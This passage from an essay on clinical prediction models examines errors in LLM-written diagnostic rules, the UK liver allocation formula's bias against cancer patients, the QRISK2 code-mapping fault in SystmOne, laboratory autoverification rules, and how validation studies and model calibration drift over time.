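- Llama's rules counted symptoms without separating core symptoms from the rest, and compared the total with an arbitrary threshold. They diagnosed bipolar I in 25 of the 30 patients, when only nine had it.

Software could have found several of these errors without any patients, because an unused input, a circular definition and two incompatible diagnoses are faults in the rules themselves. Kim and Wang cite Bowles and colleagues (2019), who used solvers to detect conflicts between medical treatments. But to see that Llama's threshold is wrong, someone has to compare it with the manual, which is written in ordinary prose.

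Kim and Wang repaired GPT-4o's program by adding 57 lines to the original 107 and removing 10, after which it diagnosed all 30 patients correctly. They propose that domain experts review such programs, but in this study they reviewed the program themselves. They also took the correct diagnoses from a program they had written by hand and checked against the manual. The perfect score therefore verifies only that the repaired program matches their reading of the manual.

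Patient 20, one of the invented patients, has had delusions, disorganized behaviour and a sense of being controlled from outside for about four weeks, and had one depressive episode in the past. The repaired program diagnoses single episode depressive disorder because its rules cover only mood disorders. A psychiatrist would surely want to investigate the delusions first.

### Whether people notice mistakes in readable models

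All of this assumes that people read rules carefully and understand them. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how well people can use a set of rules. They invented aliens who needed recipes or medicines, to keep participants from relying on prior knowledge. Participants did three tasks with each kind of rule set: choosing a recommendation, checking one the system supplied, and deciding whether it would still be correct if one fact about the alien changed.

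The experiments varied the length of the rules, how often they repeated terms and how many new concepts they defined. New concepts hurt performance more than repeated terms did. Kim and Wang's repair added several intermediate definitions to make the program correct, so making rules more faithful may also make them harder for the next reviewer to check.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied whether seeing inside a model helps people work with it. They used models that predicted house prices, and varied the number of inputs and whether participants could see how the model worked. Lage and colleagues summarize the results as showing that people found it harder to predict the output of a model with more inputs or a black box, even after seeing many examples. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) highlight the more worrying result that transparency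 may make people worse at correcting inaccurate predictions.

Participants in these experiments worked with predictions of house prices, which is different from auditing a medical formula before its release. Even so, the result counts against Rudin's confidence about the X-ray model. A hospital that relies on inspection should have some evidence that its inspectors find errors. It could, for example, plant a few errors and count how many the inspectors catch.

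### The UK liver formula

Since 20 March 2018, the UK has used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which patient is offered a donated liver. The formula predicts how long each patient would survive over the next five years with that liver and without it:

benefit = survival with the transplant − survival without it

The UK liver allocation scheme offers a liver first to the patient with the highest predicted benefit. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports that the scheme rarely allocated livers to patients with liver cancer in its first three years. These patients were also 1.58 times as likely as those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated.

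To find out why, Attia and colleagues took simulated patients with chronic liver disease and added cancer, keeping everything else the same. This made an offer less likely, because the formula predicted that cancer improves survival without a transplant. A small cancer increased this predicted survival by a factor of about 2.08. Suppose a patient would survive 1.5 years without a transplant and 4.5 years with one, a benefit of 3 years. If adding cancer doubles the first figure and leaves the second unchanged, the benefit falls to 1.5 years and the patient drops down the list.

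The formula uses ordinary regression models, but their coefficients did not reveal the problem. Narayanan and colleagues explain that patients with and without cancer have separate models, so there is no coefficient for "has cancer" that a doctor could find suspicious. The coefficients that do exist look sensible. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, lists the models' hazard ratios, the factors by which each characteristic multiplies the risk of death or deterioration on the waiting list. In the cancer model, larger tumours, a second tumour and a higher level of a tumour marker all have ratios above 1. The problem appears only when someone runs the same patient through both models.

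The reason the two models disagreed is less certain. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The methods paper shows that they were older, with a median age of 58 against 53, but their livers were working better. Their median level of bilirubin, which builds up in the blood when the liver fails, was 21, against 57 in the other group. The models adjust for bilirubin, but the cancer model was based on only 660 patients, 27 of them in hospital, so there was little evidence about very ill people with cancer.

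The way the scheme handled the year a patient joined the list may also have contributed. The models included this year, and the scheme treated all new patients as if they had joined in the earliest one. For patients without cancer this was 2006, which had the highest risk of the seven years in the data. For patients with cancer it was 2009, when the estimated risk was lower than in 2010 or 2011. This could have made patients without cancer look more urgent, although NHS Blood and Transplant does not name it as the cause.

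Raj and colleagues partly defend the formula in a reply in *The Lancet*, cited in a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay. They point out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. This could explain why cancer patients as a group survive longer on the list, but not why the same patient should live longer after developing cancer.

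Some rows of the formula are hard to interpret even on their own. In the original cancer model, the hazard ratio for each unit of the logarithm of bilirubin is 32,639.6, but an interaction multiplies it by 0.93 for every unit of sodium in the blood. At a typical sodium level of 139, the result is 32,639.6 × 0.93^139, or about 1.4. But 0.93 is rounded. The result would be 0.64 if the exact value were 0.925 and 2.9 if it were 0.935, so a reader with only this table cannot tell whether more bilirubin raises or lowers the predicted risk.

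The formula was not fully open in practice either. Narayanan and colleagues recount how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, asked the National Health Service to explain it and was repeatedly told she would not understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by the team of Ewen Harrison, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter. As late as April 2025, patient charities were still asking for the calculation to be peer reviewed and shared transparently, in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

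### How the liver scheme was corrected

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, had begun to respond before the letter appeared. Its monitoring committee had raised concerns about the small number of offers to cancer patients, and in November 2019 its advisers agreed to set up a working group. Ian Rowe, later a co-author of the letter, was a member. The group compared 14 versions of the formula on real patients from 2018–19. It decided to assign new patients to the most recent group of years and to keep only statistically significant factors. It also replaced the baseline survival curves, because few patients wait longer than two years and there was little data beyond that point.

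The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, more than four and a half years after the launch and five months before the letter. Monitoring had revealed the shortage of offers, and Attia and colleagues used simulation to trace it to the prediction. The same test would have worked just as well on a black box. The scheme's developers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, defend its overall record in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), which reports lower mortality on the waiting list in the scheme's first two years. This can be true even though the formula treated one group of patients badly.

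The update also contained an odd estimate. For patients without cancer, the hazard ratio for being in hospital was 0.55, which would mean that a hospital stay almost halved the risk of dying on the waiting list. On 23 May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant set the inpatient factor to zero after its committees discussed it. This is the same kind of edit as setting the asthma term to zero, but the formula was already in use.

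Inspection revealed another problem early, but nobody acted on it. The formula counts only five years of survival, so the benefit it calculates can provably never exceed five years. A 30-year-old might gain 40 years from a transplant and a 65-year-old 15, but both count as at most five. Younger patients also tend to survive longer without a transplant, so their scores are lower. A patient group pointed this out in 2015, three years before the launch, and the 2022 revision still kept the limit.

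Narayanan and colleagues think public discussion focused too much on the list of inputs and too little on what the formula predicts. The list can even mislead by including an input that currently makes no difference. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists donor type as an input but describes it as currently "mute", because the scheme uses the score for only one type.

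The five-year limit is visible in the definition, but no one can tell from a formula whether its coefficients are still accurate. In the original cancer model, which used data up to 2012, hepatitis C multiplied the risk on the waiting list by 1.44. When NHS Blood and Transplant added patients up to 2016, the figure fell to 0.75. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so this may be chance, but drugs that cure most hepatitis C infections arrived in those years and could have caused a real fall. Someone reading the formula in 2018 could have confirmed that the ratio was 1.44 and that it raised the predicted risk for every cancer patient with hepatitis C. They would have needed the records of more recent patients to find out whether hepatitis C still raised the risk that much.

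## Errors in software and input data

A correct formula still gives a wrong risk estimate if its inputs are wrong. People often verify a clinical calculator by typing in values and comparing its answer with one they have worked out separately, which tests the formula but not the inputs. In a busy practice, software may fetch the inputs from the patient's record, and errors can enter at every step between the patient and the screen.

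### From the patient to the screen

British GPs have used a formula called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Its inputs include age, blood pressure, body mass index, a cholesterol ratio, and conditions such as diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis. Suppose that a 60-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis has a risk of 11% when every input is correct. Her GP could still see a different number, because there are seven steps at which an error can enter:

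1. A nurse measures her blood pressure. If she has just run for a bus, the reading may be unusually high. (Hospitals also differ in how they take such measurements.)
2. The nurse types the reading into the record. A pressure of 135 may become 153, or go into another patient's file.
3. The software converts units. At 1.65 metres and 154 pounds, she has a body mass index of 25.7. A program that reads the 154 as kilograms gets 56.6, which is high but possible, so a check for impossible values may not catch it.
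4. The software looks for her diagnoses, which the record stores as codes. If the formula's list of codes comes from a different coding scheme, someone has to translate it, and the software will never find a code that the translation leaves out.
5. The software deals with missing values. If nobody has measured her cholesterol, it may substitute an average. If it finds no code for arthritis, it will probably assume that she doesn't have arthritis, so a code lost at the previous step produces no warning.
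6. The software calculates the risk. QRISK2's developers updated the formula every year, so a program could also compute an old version perfectly.
7. The screen displays the result. It may round 9.6% up to 10%, or show a score that someone stored two years ago.

An error in any of the first five steps gives the formula slightly wrong data about the patient. The formula calculates the risk correctly from those data, so reading it would not reveal the error.

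Specialists in GP records already knew that translating codes was risky. The Joint GP IT Committee's *SNOMED CT in Primary Care* recommends a single coding scheme for the whole health service, partly because mapping between schemes "in itself introduces clinical safety risks". SCIMP's *Clinical Safety and SNOMED Implementation*, a set of slides from October 2015 about the move to SNOMED CT, lists incorrect mapping tables as a danger when practices move or exchange records, and marks the assurance of the tables as done. Six months later, a software company found errors in a mapping that practices were already using.

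### The QRISK2 fault in SystmOne

The company TPP's record system, SystmOne, ran in about 2,600 GP practices. It included a calculator that TPP had adapted from QRISK2, which belonged to the firm ClinRisk. According to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), TPP identified a code mapping error in the calculator in April 2016 and resolved it in June.

*QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (Digital Health, 2016) gives TPP's explanation of the errors. Some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and more errors arose when QRISK2's codes were translated from the Read 2 scheme into CTV3, which SystmOne used. A missing code would usually make a patient look healthier, but a code attached to the wrong condition could make a patient look sicker. This may be why the medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), warned of both underestimates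 and overestimates.

The error was in how data were mapped from the medical record, not in the formula. NHS England's letter to practices, printed in Pulse's *In full*, says that the problem occurred when the calculator filled in its fields from the record, or when a practice used the scores to search for high-risk patients. It did not affect the score if doctors cleared the fields and typed in the data themselves, and it did not affect the QRISK2 website. Testing the calculator by typing in values would therefore not have revealed this error.

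Some of the errors dated from 2009, so they lasted for up to seven years. It is less clear how TPP found them, because NHS England's specification does not explain what prompted the discovery, and part of the account that the board heard in July 2016 is redacted in the minutes of NHS England's *Board Meeting Held in Private* (2019). Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP told GPs about the scale of the problem on 29 April. TPP disabled the calculator only after the MHRA told it to, and the MHRA said it would investigate why the tool had stayed in use for so long.

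TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected. The estimate is rough because it multiplies about 100 patients per practice by 2,600 practices, and NHS England's letter describes the 100 as the most that an average practice might need to review. The total is therefore closer to the number of reviews than to the number of wrong scores. The review lists also compared old scores with new ones based on current data, so some differences reflected real changes in risk, because patients had grown older or started treatment. The MHRA gave no count in its statement, mentioning only "a limited number of patients" and a low overall risk.

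The case also shows that reviewing each score can fail to catch errors. The calculator was officially an advisory tool, and a doctor who used it in a consultation could question the score. Yet the errors survived for years, probably because the wrong scores looked reasonable. According to NHS England's letter, the average gap between old and new scores was relatively small. If the calculator missed the woman's arthritis and gave her a risk of 8% instead of 11%, her GP would have had no reason to doubt the score. Since 2014, national guidance had recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose risk was above 10% if lifestyle changes were not enough, so her GP would not have offered them to her.

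A better test would have entered invented patients into SystmOne as coded records and compared their scores with those from the website. It would have needed at least one patient for every relevant code, because each code can go missing separately. TPP would also have had to repeat the test after any change to the codes, the record system or the formula. In its letter, NHS England says that the repaired calculator "has been validated for use", but checking that software finds the right codes is only verification.

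### Correcting scores that doctors had already used

Fixing the software did not correct the scores already stored in patients' records. TPP sent practices lists of patients to review, and in June 2016 the health service's data centre alerted other practices to affected patients who had since joined them. NHS England ranked the patients by urgency, starting with those who were not taking statins and whose risk had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. But Pulse's *Half of practices haven't begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports that more than 1,000 practices had still not opened their lists. TPP later funded a payment of £6.50 per affected patient, which would come to about £1.7 million for 260,000 people. Practices had until 31 October 2017 to start any treatment the reviews showed was needed.

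For some patients, nobody could work out what their original score should have been, because treatment prompted by the wrong score had changed one of the inputs. Suppose a man had started statins because of a score of 12%, and his new score was 8%. The original score may have been too high, or the statins may have lowered his cholesterol. NHS England advised doctors to tell such patients that their untreated risk was unknown, and to let them choose between continuing statins and a trial without them. If a patient stopped, his GP could recalculate the score each year.

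### Typing errors in long and short forms

Doctors who typed in the data themselves avoided the mapping error but could still mistype entries. At the 1% error rate that Rudin assumes for COMPAS, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one error. For the six items of a score such as 2HELPS2B, the chance is 1 − 0.99^6, or 5.9%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one field doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next. In practice, a tired clerk may make several mistakes on one form and none on the next ten. The average would still be 1.3 errors per long form, but fewer forms would contain any. If forms with errors had five on average, only 26% of forms would be affected (1.3 / 5). The figure for the short form depends much less on the assumption, because six entries with a 1% error rate can't put errors on more than 6% of forms,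 however the errors are distributed.

A short form has fewer errors, but each one is likely to matter more. If someone forgets to tick the prior seizure for the patient who scored 2 on the 2HELPS2B card, the predicted risk falls from 27% to 12%. One wrong entry among the 130 in COMPAS might barely change the result, though Rudin says typing errors there have sometimes determined whether a defendant got bail. She adds that such errors can be considered procedurally unfair, because two identical people may get different decisions at random.

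Transparency makes these errors easier to catch. A doctor who sees which of the six items are ticked can notice the missing seizure and correct the total at once. A defendant who sees only a COMPAS score can't tell whether it contains a mistake, or how much a mistake changed it.

Typing errors and mapping errors need different remedies. A mapping error affects every patient with the same code, but correcting the mapping fixes it until the software or codes change. Typing errors keep occurring at random. One way to catch them without reviewing the predictions is to have two clerks fill in each form separately and let software flag the differences. An error then gets through only if both clerks mistype the same field in the same way. At the same error rate, and again assuming independence, this would happen on at most 1.3% of the 130-item forms and 0.06% of the six-item ones.

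### Laboratory results that no person reviews

Clinical laboratories have long faced a similar problem. They produce far more results than their staff can comfortably read, so many let software release results that no person has looked at. This practice, called autoverification, resembles an automated review of outputs, because the software checks each result and determines whether a person needs to see it.

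*Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (Marquardt, Stang and colleagues, 2019), a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), explains how to design an autoverification system. It requires the laboratory's medical staff to establish, document and test the rules. A laboratory can reach an autoverification rate of 50% fairly quickly, and more than 95% may be possible, which would leave staff fewer than 50 results in every 1,000 to review.

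The rules themselves are simple. For potassium in the blood, a laboratory might use these, in order:

1. If the result is not a number, hold it for a person.
2. If the analyser reports a malfunction, hold it.
3. If the result is below 3.0 or above 6.0 millimoles per litre, hold it.
4. If it differs by more than 1.0 from the patient's last result, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Suppose a patient's potassium result was 4.1 yesterday and is 5.4 today. Today's result is within the limits, but the software compares it with yesterday's (laboratories call this a delta check) and holds it because of the sudden rise. A member of staff then looks for the reason. The patient may be getting worse, but the tube may also contain someone else's blood, or blood cells may have burst in it and released potassium.

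Analysers attach flags to their results, and the rules have to treat different flags differently. In Marquardt and colleagues' examples, flags for results above or below the normal range need no action. If a result is above the range that the instrument can measure reliably, the software holds all the tests and the laboratory dilutes the sample. An abnormal result can therefore go straight to the patient's record if there is no reason to doubt the measurement.

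The guideline also warns of an error similar to the SystmOne fault. The code that an analyser displays may differ from the code it sends to the laboratory's computer. If a programmer copies the displayed code into a rule for holding faulty results, the rule may never hold any, even though it looks correct to anyone who reads it. Codes also vary between models from the same manufacturer, so each instrument should have its own rules. Marquardt and colleagues say that rule sets bought from a vendor can be "ineffective and potentially dangerous" if staff do not understand such local differences. For example, a laboratory that often receives clotted samples may want to hold low results that another laboratory could safely release.

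### When laboratories check their rules again

The rules need to be tested again after they are first put into use. *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (Neeley et al., CLSI, 2006) covers validation after changes to the algorithm or software, and periodic revalidation. CLSI has archived this guideline but still considers it technically valid. The newer guideline by Marquardt and colleagues covers periodic revalidation and version control for the rules. CLSI reaffirmed it without changes in June 2025.

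American laboratories must also comply with federal regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 493.1291 Standard* (2011) requires a system that carries results accurately and reliably from data entry to the final report, explicitly including results calculated from other data.

One common calculated result is LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind. The Friedewald formula estimates it from three measurements:

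LDL = total cholesterol − HDL cholesterol − triglycerides / 2.2

The Friedewald equation estimates LDL cholesterol by subtracting HDL cholesterol, and triglycerides divided by 2.2, from total cholesterol. The divisor is 2.2 for values in millimoles per litre and 5 for values in milligrams per decilitre. With total cholesterol of 6.2, HDL of 1.3 and triglycerides of 1.7, all in millimoles per litre, LDL is 4.1. If a software update changed the divisor to 5, the result would be 4.6, which is plausible enough to pass most limits. A laboratory could find the mistake by recalculating a few results by hand, but only if it did so after the update.

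The federal standard gives no interval for checking calculations. Federal guidance for inspectors says only that laboratories must "periodically" verify results that arrive electronically from another laboratory or from elsewhere in their own. The current regulations, in the eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, also require laboratories to keep monitoring the overall quality of testing and correct any problems. Laboratories accredited by the College of American Pathologists must also meet its checklists, including the *Laboratory General Checklist*, which has a section on autoverification. The College publishes these requirements in dated editions, such as the *CAP Accreditation Checklists* (2025), so a laboratory should take its schedule from the edition in force rather than from an old procedure manual.

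### Measurements and predictions

Laboratories therefore offer a precedent for using simple, readable rules in place of a person who reviews every result. Their safeguards would also suit a risk calculator. For example, a practice could hold a QRISK2 score for a doctor to review if the cholesterol value was missing or the score had doubled within a year. It could also retest the whole path from record to screen after every software update.

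But autoverification removes only the laboratory's review. The potassium result still goes to a doctor, who knows the patient and decides what to do about it. If a hospital acts on a risk score without review, it may do so without a decision from anyone who knows the patient.

Laboratories can also check a result quickly. They can measure the potassium again, run a control sample of known concentration, or check a calculated LDL by measuring LDL directly. Nobody can check a ten-year risk of 11% this way. If the woman with arthritis has no heart attack or stroke in that time, the prediction may still have been correct, because 89 of every 100 such patients would not have one. Only the outcomes of a large group can show whether the risks are accurate, and they take years to collect. A practice that began comparing its QRISK2 scores with ten-year outcomes in 2009 would have had its first complete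 results in 2019, three years after TPP found the mapping errors.

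## What an accuracy study shows and how it goes out of date

When a practice compares QRISK2's predicted risks with its patients' outcomes, the result depends on both the model and that group of patients. The 2HELPS2B card has the same six items everywhere, but its ratio of observed to expected seizures can differ from one hospital to another, or in the same hospital five years later.

### How precisely a study can measure accuracy

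A study covers only some of the patients a hospital will treat, so its result depends partly on chance. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 2,000 patients, and 200 of them have the event. For an observed share p among n patients, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The observed risk is 10%, plus or minus 1.3 percentage points, so the true risk is probably between 8.7% and 11.3%, close to the prediction. But suppose that 100 of these patients have diabetes, and 10 of those 100 have the event. The observed risk is again 10%, with a margin of 5.9 points, so the study cannot rule out a true risk of 5% or 15% for patients with diabetes.

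If none of the 100 patients in a group has the event, the true risk may still be 3%, because at that risk about one in 20 groups of 100 would have no events (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

The number of events matters more than the number of patients. With 200 events among 2,000 patients, the margin of error on the observed-to-expected ratio is about 13%. If only 20 of the 2,000 have the event, the margin is about 44%, which would hide a serious error.

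*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites rules of thumb that call for at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, usually the patients who had the event. It also mentions newer, more refined calculations. A hospital can calculate how many patients it needs from the precision it wants. To measure the ratio of observed to predicted events to within 10%, it needs about 350 events if the risk is 10%, or about 3,500 patients. For an operation with a 3% death rate, it needs about 370 deaths and 12,400 patients. A heart unit that performs 1,200 operations a year would take more than ten years to collect them, and by then the earliest operations would be a poor guide to current surgery.

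Some researchers call a model validated if its c-statistic in new patients exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or if the confidence interval around the new c-statistic includes the original one. Van Calster and colleagues object that such criteria have no scientific basis. Small studies are more likely to meet the interval criterion simply because their confidence intervals are wider. Neither criterion measures calibration.

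### Why the same model performs differently elsewhere

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can permanently validate a prediction model, because patients differ from place to place, people measure things differently, and both patients and measurements change over time.

Their main example of differences between patients is a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, which covered 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients with an ovarian tumour had a malignant one, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models also ranked patients better at the specialist centres, with c-statistics of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

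A model can rank patients less well in a new place because the patients there are more alike. If everyone in a clinic is between 60 and 65, age does little to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. When researchers tested 104 models for heart disease on data from clinical trials, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall to the narrow range of patients that trials often admit.

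Calibration can differ greatly between groups of patients, as it did for the Wang model, which predicts whether a patient admitted with COVID-19 will die in hospital. Researchers tested the model on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled observed-to-expected ratio was 0.65, so about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. But the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the ratio would fall in a new group, ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so if the model predicted 100 deaths at a new hospital, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189.

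A new hospital therefore couldn't tell from these 24 tests whether the model would overestimate or underestimate its own death rate. Multiplying every prediction by 0.65 would correct the average, but the ratio at a new hospital could still be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.9.

The model's predictions were also too extreme. Its pooled calibration slope was 0.50, where 1 is ideal, so the log-odds of death varied only half as much as the model predicted. If the predictions were otherwise correct, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have a true risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% would have a true risk of 25%.

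Measurement also differs between places, even for inputs that look simple. The Wells score is a points system for assessing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. For one item, doctors judge whether a clot is more likely than any other diagnosis. They often disagree, and their agreement was 0.50 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Clinicians can differ in how they record even a seemingly simple fact, such as whether a patient takes hormonal therapy. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as taking it ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. A later survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and that those who recorded high rates had asked more thoroughly.

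More careful measurement can therefore make a model less accurate. Suppose the records used to build a model mention hormonal therapy only for patients on high doses, because nobody asked the others. A hospital that asks everyone will also record it for patients on low doses, and the model will give them points that fit only the high-dose group.

Doctors can also disagree about the outcome. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. Two hospitals that tested the same model against their own radiologists could therefore get different results even on the same images.

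A neural network may also rely on features of the measurement process that nobody meant it to use. One network predicted hip fractures from X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. The c-statistic fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight and other characteristics. It fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also matched the X-rays on factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the request. The network might therefore be almost useless at a hospital with one scanner.

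Van Calster and colleagues would find it reassuring if a model had performed well, and about equally well, in tens of places with recent data. Even that might not be enough, because the model could fail in the next place and nobody knows how patients will change.

This is a strong argument against calling any model "validated" without saying where and when it was validated. But a hospital only needs predictions that are accurate enough for its own patients, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation study before use. If a large local study finds predictions close to the observed risks, the hospital has good evidence that the model suits its patients for now.

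### What can change: inputs, outcomes and the link between them

Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, sort dataset shifts by what has changed. They write X for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of patients. For example, a hospital uses a model on children when its developers had studied only adults.
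- Prior probability shift is a change in P(Y), how common the outcome is.
- Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the risk for patients with the same inputs. Vaccination, for example, could lower the risk of death for COVID-19 patients with the same symptoms on admission.

These shifts often occur together, because the overall rate of an outcome is the average of the risks in each group, weighted by the size of the group:

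P(Y) = sum over all groups of P(Y|X) × P(X)

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 2% risk of dying after an operation for patients under 75 and a 10% risk for older patients. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the death rate rises from 3.6% to 6%. The average prediction rises by the same amount, so the model remains accurate. But if better surgery halves the risk for older patients, the model still predicts 10% for people whose risk is now 5%, and checking the inputs would not reveal the error.

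When 2HELPS2B was used at new hospitals, the main change seems to have been in the mix of patients. The card still worked well because the link between its items and seizures had hardly changed.

A change in how common the outcome is has a large effect on what a positive result means. Take the two rates of malignant tumours in the ovarian study, 26% and 10%, and a hypothetical test that detects 90% of cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of patients without cancer (its specificity). For every 1,000 patients:

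| | Specialist centre (26%) | Other centre (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 260 | 100 |
| Correct positive results | 234 | 90 |
| Patients without cancer | 740 | 900 |
| False positive results | 74 | 90 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 76% | 50% |

A positive result at either centre multiplies the odds of cancer by the same factor:

sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

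At the specialist centre, the odds before the test are 26 to 74, or 0.35. Multiplying by 9 gives 3.16, which is a probability of 76%. At the other centre, the odds rise from 0.11 to 1, a probability of 50%. A surgeon who learned at the specialist centre to operate on every positive result would be wrong half the time at the other one. Negative results would be more reliable there, since the share that miss a cancer would fall from 3.8% to 1.2%.

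The test has not changed in this example, and a check of the software would find nothing wrong. Real moves between hospitals can be worse, because sensitivity and specificity may change too. Wan and colleagues describe a model for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) that researchers had developed on patients in secondary care. When others tested it in primary care, its sensitivity and specificity were both lower.

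### Ten years of heart surgery

EuroSCORE is a published regression formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) investigated why it had lost calibration. The study used records of 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011, from the database of the Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery in Great Britain and Ireland.

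| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, as reported | 0.76 | 0.37 |

The formula already overestimated risk at the start, and by the end it predicted nearly three deaths for every one that occurred. Yet it still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, with a c-statistic between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. A hospital that checked only the c-statistic would have missed the growing overestimate.

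Two changes widened the gap between predicted and actual deaths. The patients became riskier by the formula's measures, so it predicted more deaths. Their average age rose from 64.6 to 67.2, and fewer of them had a coronary bypass as their only procedure. At the same time, patients with the same risk factors became more likely to survive, and *Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* attributes much of the lost calibration to this fall in baseline risk. Better anaesthesia and surgery may explain both changes, by helping patients survive and by making surgeons more willing to operate on people they would once have turned away.

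If the error was the same at every level of risk, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% at the end of the period had a real risk of about 3.7%, and might have refused a worthwhile operation. Hospitals also used EuroSCORE to compare their actual death rates with the rates it predicted for their patients. By 2011, a hospital with twice the national death rate for similar patients would have had 74% of the deaths it predicted, so the hospital would still have looked better than expected.

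The gap continued to widen after 2011. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers a national series of operations from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 70 to 79, average predicted mortality rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while actual mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. The ratio of actual to predicted mortality fell from 0.65 to 0.28.

The developers of EuroSCORE responded with a new formula, EuroSCORE II, based on 22,381 patients in 43 countries. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023), van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues tested it on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. They divided the data into three-month periods so that each would contain about 100 deaths, following the usual rule of thumb. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, so the formula overestimated risk in every period. But they found no substantial change in its performance over time,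 even though the patients changed considerably, with planned operations falling from 75% to 54% of the total.

Drift is therefore not inevitable, at least over seven years. The Dutch error was there from the start, and a local study in 2013 could have found it. However, van Dijk and colleagues had to estimate at least one missing value for 35.7% of the patients. More values were missing in the first two years, so the researchers could have missed a small change in performance.

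*Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model*, a study at a single Dutch hospital, reports the opposite, that the formula underestimated mortality among 2,296 patients, of whom 55 (2.4%) died. With so few deaths, the confidence interval for mortality runs from about 1.8% to 3.0%. The study also compares the death rate with the median predicted risk, which was 1.6%. Expected deaths should be calculated from the mean, which is higher than the median because a few heart surgery patients have very high risks. The formula may therefore have underestimated deaths by less than this comparison suggests, or not at all.

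### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

Heart surgery changed in many ways in those ten years, so it may be an unusual case. Sharon Davis and colleagues studied a more general problem, sudden kidney injury in hospital, in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They built seven regression and machine learning models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

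The pattern was similar to EuroSCORE's. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with c-statistics around 0.75, but all of them increasingly overestimated risk. The share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting an average of 7.7% would have ended with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.81.

Models can also drift towards underestimating risk. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* describes a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. Its calibration intercept, which should be 0, was 0.321 when the researchers left the model unchanged and 0.034 when they retrained it every week. By the usual convention, an intercept of 0.321 means that the odds of admission were about 1.38 times the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 20%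 would correspond to a true risk of about 26%.

### Whether simple models drift less

Defenders of transparent models could accept this and still argue that simple models need fewer checks. A complex model can learn patterns that exist only in one hospital or one year, and those patterns are likely to disappear first. Wan and colleagues suggest that when the link between inputs and outcomes changes, the performance of highly non-linear models such as neural networks drops more. A simple regression averages over fine details, so the broad relationship it captures may still hold.

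Davis found the opposite. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models of kidney injury but stayed small and stable for two machine learning models, a neural network and a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Her thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), also covers models of death within 30 days of admission. She concludes that regression models need more frequent evaluation and updating than machine learning models.

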